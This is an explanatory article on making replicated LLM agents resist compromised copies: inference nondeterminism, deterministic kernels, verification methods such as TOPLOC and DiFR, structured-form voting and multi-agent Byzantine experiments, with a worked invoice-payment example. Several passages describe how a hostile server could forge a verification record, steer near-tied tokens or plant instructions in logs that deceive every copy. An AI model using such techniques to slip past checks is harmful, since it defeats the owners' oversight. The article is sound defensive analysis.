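Three uncompromised replicas of a registry can outvote a compromised one because they give the same answer to the same request. Copies of an AI agent may answer the same request differently even when none is compromised, so an attacker who controls one copy can pass off a false answer as ordinary variation.

### Why copies of a model differ

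A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, and the server usually picks at random among the high-scoring tokens, which is called *sampling*. A setting called the *temperature* controls how random this choice is. At temperature 0 the server always picks the highest-scoring token, so identical copies should produce identical text.

In practice, copies of the same model often give different outputs for the same input. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test in which a large Qwen model was asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York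 City".

The differences come from rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 again changes nothing. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

A model server handles many users' requests together in a *batch*, and it adds numbers in whatever order is fastest for a batch of that size. The size depends on how many other people are using the server. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the resulting differences are tiny but can change the choice between two tokens with nearly equal scores. Once two copies choose different tokens, each continues from its own text.

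*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) adds two more causes: the type of GPU and the way an operator divides a model among several GPUs. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that giving every copy the same *seed*, the number that determines its random choices, removes only the variation from sampling. Copies may also differ because they read the same log a second apart and see different entries.

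### Do the classical guarantees still apply?

In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (April 2026), Chu argues that classical guarantees against Byzantine faults do not apply to networks of LLM-based agents, because they assume deterministic, verifiable behaviour, while agents' outputs vary and their reasoning is opaque. Chu also argues that agents may go bad gradually, and that the number of bad agents can grow as an attack spreads.

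Chu cites Jo and Park (2025) for a proof that agents with varying outputs need new methods of verification, but their paper, *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, contains no such proof. It proposes a voting system built largely from existing tools, including a broadcast protocol that prevents a hostile agent from sending different messages to different peers. The survey's reference list includes the paper twice, with different authors.

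Chu is right that replication requires deterministic programs, as Castro and Liskov stated in 1999. The other objections are weaker. Castro and Liskov's method works without detecting bad replicas, so it makes no difference whether they go bad suddenly or gradually. It also works without a count of them, as long as there are never more than *f* at once. An attack that spread from agent to agent could break that limit, but so could one that spread among ordinary servers.

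Castro and Liskov had already dealt with a small case of varying output. A file service records when each file last changed, but the replicas' clocks never agree exactly. They had the primary propose a time, which the other replicas check and, if it is acceptable, all record. The replicas have to apply the same test to the proposal, but they don't have to produce it independently. A company could likewise have one copy of an agent propose an output and the other copies check it.

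### Making the model repeatable

The most direct way to meet Chu's objection is to remove the variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the GPU routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 replies about Feynman were then identical.

The method slows models down. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used model server, adopted the method. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts SGLang's overhead at about 34%, compared with about 62% for the original version. The slowdown varies with the model and hardware, and *IsoMoE* (2026) cites tests in which SGLang's repeatable mode cut throughput by up to 52%.

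*LLM-42* (2026) proposes an approach that takes less computation. The server generates tokens the fast way, recomputes them in a fixed order, and discards and redoes any that differ. It does this only for requests that need repeatable answers, so the extra computation depends on the number of those requests. A company could use it for payments and run everything else at full speed.

Thinking Machines Lab's method works only when the copies use the same type of hardware and the same software versions, which conflicts with the advice to make replicas different. Researchers are working on getting identical results from different hardware, but for now an owner can vary the administrators, networks and cloud accounts more easily than the GPUs. The copies also need exactly the same input, even the same timestamp at the top of a log.

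Repeatability also means that a planted instruction that deceives one copy will deceive every other copy that reads it. The vote can then detect that an intruder has altered one copy's answer, but it can't detect a wrong answer that all the copies share.

### Recomputing an answer within a tolerance

An owner can have one trusted machine check the work of another instead of running several copies. The checker runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and recomputes the scores for all the tokens in one pass. This is faster than writing the text because the checker doesn't have to wait for each token before starting on the next. The checker accepts small differences and raises an alarm at large ones.

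*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks the model's internal calculations. For every 32 tokens, the server records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer and compresses them into 258 bytes. The checker recomputes the values and accepts the record if no more than 38 differ in rough size and the finer differences are also small.

With the threshold of 38, the method made no errors in Ong and colleagues' tests. Honest servers with different GPUs or attention software differed from the checker on at most 28 values. When the researchers secretly added instructions to the prompt, even just a short order to praise tacos, at least 67 values differed. With a different model, at least 125 did. A check took 81 milliseconds, whereas an earlier method based on cryptographic proof took 803 seconds to check a single step of a similar model. Ong and colleagues warn that smaller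 changes to a prompt or model are harder to detect.

A more serious weakness is that the record doesn't show how the server chose the text. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, point out that a hostile server could write any text, run the correct model over it and submit a perfect record. An intruder could use this method to insert a command into an agent's reply.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore also check the choice of tokens. The server and the checker agree on a seed, which fixes a random number *g* for each possible token at each step. The server must choose the token with the highest total ℓ + *Tg*, where ℓ is the model's score and *T* is the temperature. For each token, the checker calculates

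gap = (highest total of any token) − (total of the token the server chose)

Suppose the highest total is 9.5. If the server chose a token with a total of 9.4, rounding could explain the gap of 0.1. But if it chose a token that is part of an attacker's account number and has a total of 1.5, rounding could hardly explain the gap of 8.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in the tests, but that is too few to compare whole texts. If 2% of tokens differed independently, only 13% of 100-token replies would match from beginning to end. The checker avoids this by recomputing each token from the text the server wrote, so one difference doesn't affect the rest.

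To test the method, Karvonen and colleagues tried to detect servers that stored the model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 to save money. With 300 tokens of output, the checker could distinguish these servers from honest ones almost perfectly. Detecting subtler changes took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, and the method sometimes missed the smallest changes when the honest servers used different hardware. They mostly allowed false alarms on 1% of honest samples. If the company in the example checked one sample from each of its 600 agents every day, that rate would produce six false alarms a day.

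These tests covered wrong settings and simulated bugs but did not include an intruder who changes one command. A false account number would probably stand out immediately, but an attacker could still choose between nearly tied tokens, and that might be enough to change a yes-or-no decision.

The checker also needs its own copy of the model, so a company that rents a closed model can't run this check and has to rely on the provider. And the check covers only how the model processed the text it received. If an intruder on a worker rewrites the prompt but leaves the model alone, the output will still pass, because the model processed the altered prompt correctly.

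### Comparing actions and replicating the software around the model

Copies of an agent may explain themselves differently but choose the same action. An owner can have each copy fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the action, the target and the amount, and compare only the forms. "Pay the March invoice" and "Settle the outstanding balance" then count as the same vote if the account, amount and invoice number match. This works even if the copies run on different models and hardware, and it works with closed models. It can't resolve disagreements about what to do, such as whether a service needs a restart.

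A company can also run one copy of the agent and replicate only the ordinary software around it. The agent proposes a payment, and four copies of a small policy program check it against fixed rules, much as Castro and Liskov's replicas check the primary's clock. The policy program is deterministic, so the classical guarantees apply to it in full. This is much cheaper because the company pays for one run of the model instead of four.

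Rules can't express everything. A captured agent can still propose a payment that the company doesn't owe without breaking any rule. Several agents that each read the invoice could notice this, which is the main reason to let agents vote.

### Experiments with voting agents

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, reported that seven agents could reach correct answers when six of them were Byzantine. Their method, CP-WBFT, gives more weight to more confident agents. It measures confidence by asking the model or by using a small trained program to read it from the model's internal values. With the second technique and every agent connected to every other, all seven agents ended with the correct answer to every question.

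Zheng and colleagues used a small, easy test of ten questions per task, covering school mathematics and the handling of sensitive requests. They picked the questions because strong models did well on them and weak models did badly. The "Byzantine" agents were just weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside the stronger GPT-4o-mini. When the agents stated their own confidence, the results were also much worse on sensitive requests. In one network with a weak agent at the centre, the share of correct answers fell from 17% to 4%.

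In Jo and Park's system, some agents write answers and separate agents judge them, each scoring every answer on five criteria. The system combines the scores with a *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few extreme scores can't move this point far. The system chose the correct answer to 71 of 100 difficult exam questions. Jo and Park estimated that two kinds of quorum voting would get 64 and 50, but they did not run those methods. They assumed that each vote would settle on a middling answer with just enough support.

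They also added hostile judges to a group of eight honest ones on one question. The hostile judges gave full marks to a bad answer and none to the others. A correct answer still won with up to six hostile judges but lost with seven, although honest judges were still a majority of the 15. The honest judges, as a group, also scored one wrong answer higher than two of the correct ones.

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested CP-WBFT against attackers that lie about their confidence and compared it with their own method. In their method, each agent scores the answers it receives and ignores what the senders claim about them. The agent discards up to *F* answers that score lower than its own, then revises its answer. *F* is the number of bad neighbours the agent should be able to withstand.

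This works only if agents have enough connections. Lee and colleagues require that, in any two separate groups of agents, at least one agent has *F* + 1 or more neighbours outside its own group. Otherwise, discarding *F* answers could cut some agents off from the rest.

The table shows how often the majority of the seven agents ended with the correct answer. Each range covers the networks tested.

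| Problems | Bad agents among the seven | CP-WBFT | Lee and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 school competition problems | 1 attacker, 2 weak models | 35–43% | 79–80% |
| AIME 2025, a harder competition | 1 attacker, 2 weak models | 0% | 77–83% |
| HMMT-25, a university-run competition | 3 attackers | 10% | 93% |

In the last test, all four honest agents had the right answer to every problem before exchanging any messages. A plain majority vote at that point would have scored 100%. After discussion with the attackers, even the better method scored only 93%, and it needs 91 model calls per problem instead of seven. When answers are easy to compare and most agents are honest and competent, it seems better to count the votes before any discussion.

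These experiments used single questions with known answers. Lee and colleagues list tool use, longer exchanges and other kinds of attacker as untested.

### Why 85.7% does not refute the one-third limit

The one-third limit is a limit on what a method can guarantee against nodes that may do anything. Zheng and colleagues instead measured how one method performed against weak models that were trying to answer correctly. In the mathematics test with stated confidence, 70% of the agents' first answers were right, although six of the seven agents counted as Byzantine. Even if the strong agent was always right, the other six must have been right at least 65% of the time. An attacker who controlled those six agents would not let them answer correctly so often.

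The questions also had answers that an agent could work out alone. A lieutenant in Lamport and colleagues' story can't calculate what the commander ordered, and a registry replica can't deduce whether an owner has revoked an agent. The limit applies to cases like these, where they have to rely on what others tell them. When agents can recognise a correct answer, one honest agent may be enough to persuade the rest.

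Finally, CP-WBFT relies on the confidence each agent reports. When Lee and colleagues had attackers always claim complete confidence, the method failed with only one attacker among seven agents. Reading confidence from the model's internal values wouldn't solve this on a captured host, because the intruder could report false values too.

### A payment with one captured host

Suppose the company in the example receives an invoice for $18,400. Four agents on four different workers each read the invoice and the supplier's record, then fill in a form with the account, amount and invoice number. The payment service pays only if three forms match. An attacker controls the worker that runs the fourth agent.

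| What the agents submit | Largest number of matching forms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three honest agents agree, and the captured one names the attacker's account | 3 | The supplier gets the correct amount |
| One honest agent wrongly deducts a discount, and the captured one names the attacker's account | 2 | No payment, and a person decides |
| One honest agent wrongly deducts a discount, and the captured one copies the mistake | 2 against 2 | No payment, and a person decides |
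| The supplier's record already contains the attacker's account, and all four copy it | 4 | The attacker gets the money |

Requiring three matching forms means at least two honest agents must have agreed. If two were enough, the attacker could turn one honest agent's mistake into a payment. Voting can't prevent the last outcome, because the agents all rely on the same false source, as Bybit's signers did. A fixed rule would help, such as requiring a phone call to the supplier before the first payment to a new account.

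Honest mistakes also determine how often a person has to step in. If each agent fills in the form correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, at least three of the four forms will be correct and match in 98.6% of cases. If the attacker stops one agent from cooperating, the three honest agents all have to be right, which happens 85.7% of the time. The share of payments without three correct forms then rises from 1.4% to 14.3%, and the owner could treat such a rise as a sign of a break-in.

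The protection depends on where the agents run, how they reach the model, and which machines count the forms. If the company picked the four agents at random from all 600, at least two would share a worker 42% of the time. An attacker who took over that worker could block every payment, and a mistake by one other agent would be enough to let a wrong payment through. The example company also has only one gateway, so an intruder there could change all four agents' answers. The agents need separate routes to the model, and the machines that hold shares of the payment key should each count the forms themselves.

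### What agents can and cannot vote on

Voting works best when a decision has few possible outcomes and every copy can reach it from the same evidence.

| Decision | What the copies can compare | What the vote can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Let one agent contact another | The registry's yes or no | A request made with a stolen identity |
| Pay an invoice | Account, amount and invoice number | A false record that every copy reads |
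| Restart a service | The service's name and a yes or no | A planted log entry that deceives every copy |
| Accept a new program | Results of the same tests on several machines | A hidden flaw that the tests don't cover |
| Write a report or a plan | Scores from judges, but not the text itself | A false claim that the judges find convincing |

Copies will rarely write the same program or report. An owner can run a program's tests on several machines and compare the results, which are usually the same on every uncompromised machine. For a report, judges like Jo and Park's can choose a good version, but they can't guarantee that all its statements are true.

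Long tasks need a vote at each step that affects the outside world. Four copies of an agent can't each send the same email or restart the same server, so they have to agree before one of them acts. Afterwards, all four should continue from the same record of what happened, or their next proposals will diverge. Running four copies also costs the company about four times as much in model use, which may be reasonable for making large payments but is hard to justify for reading a log.
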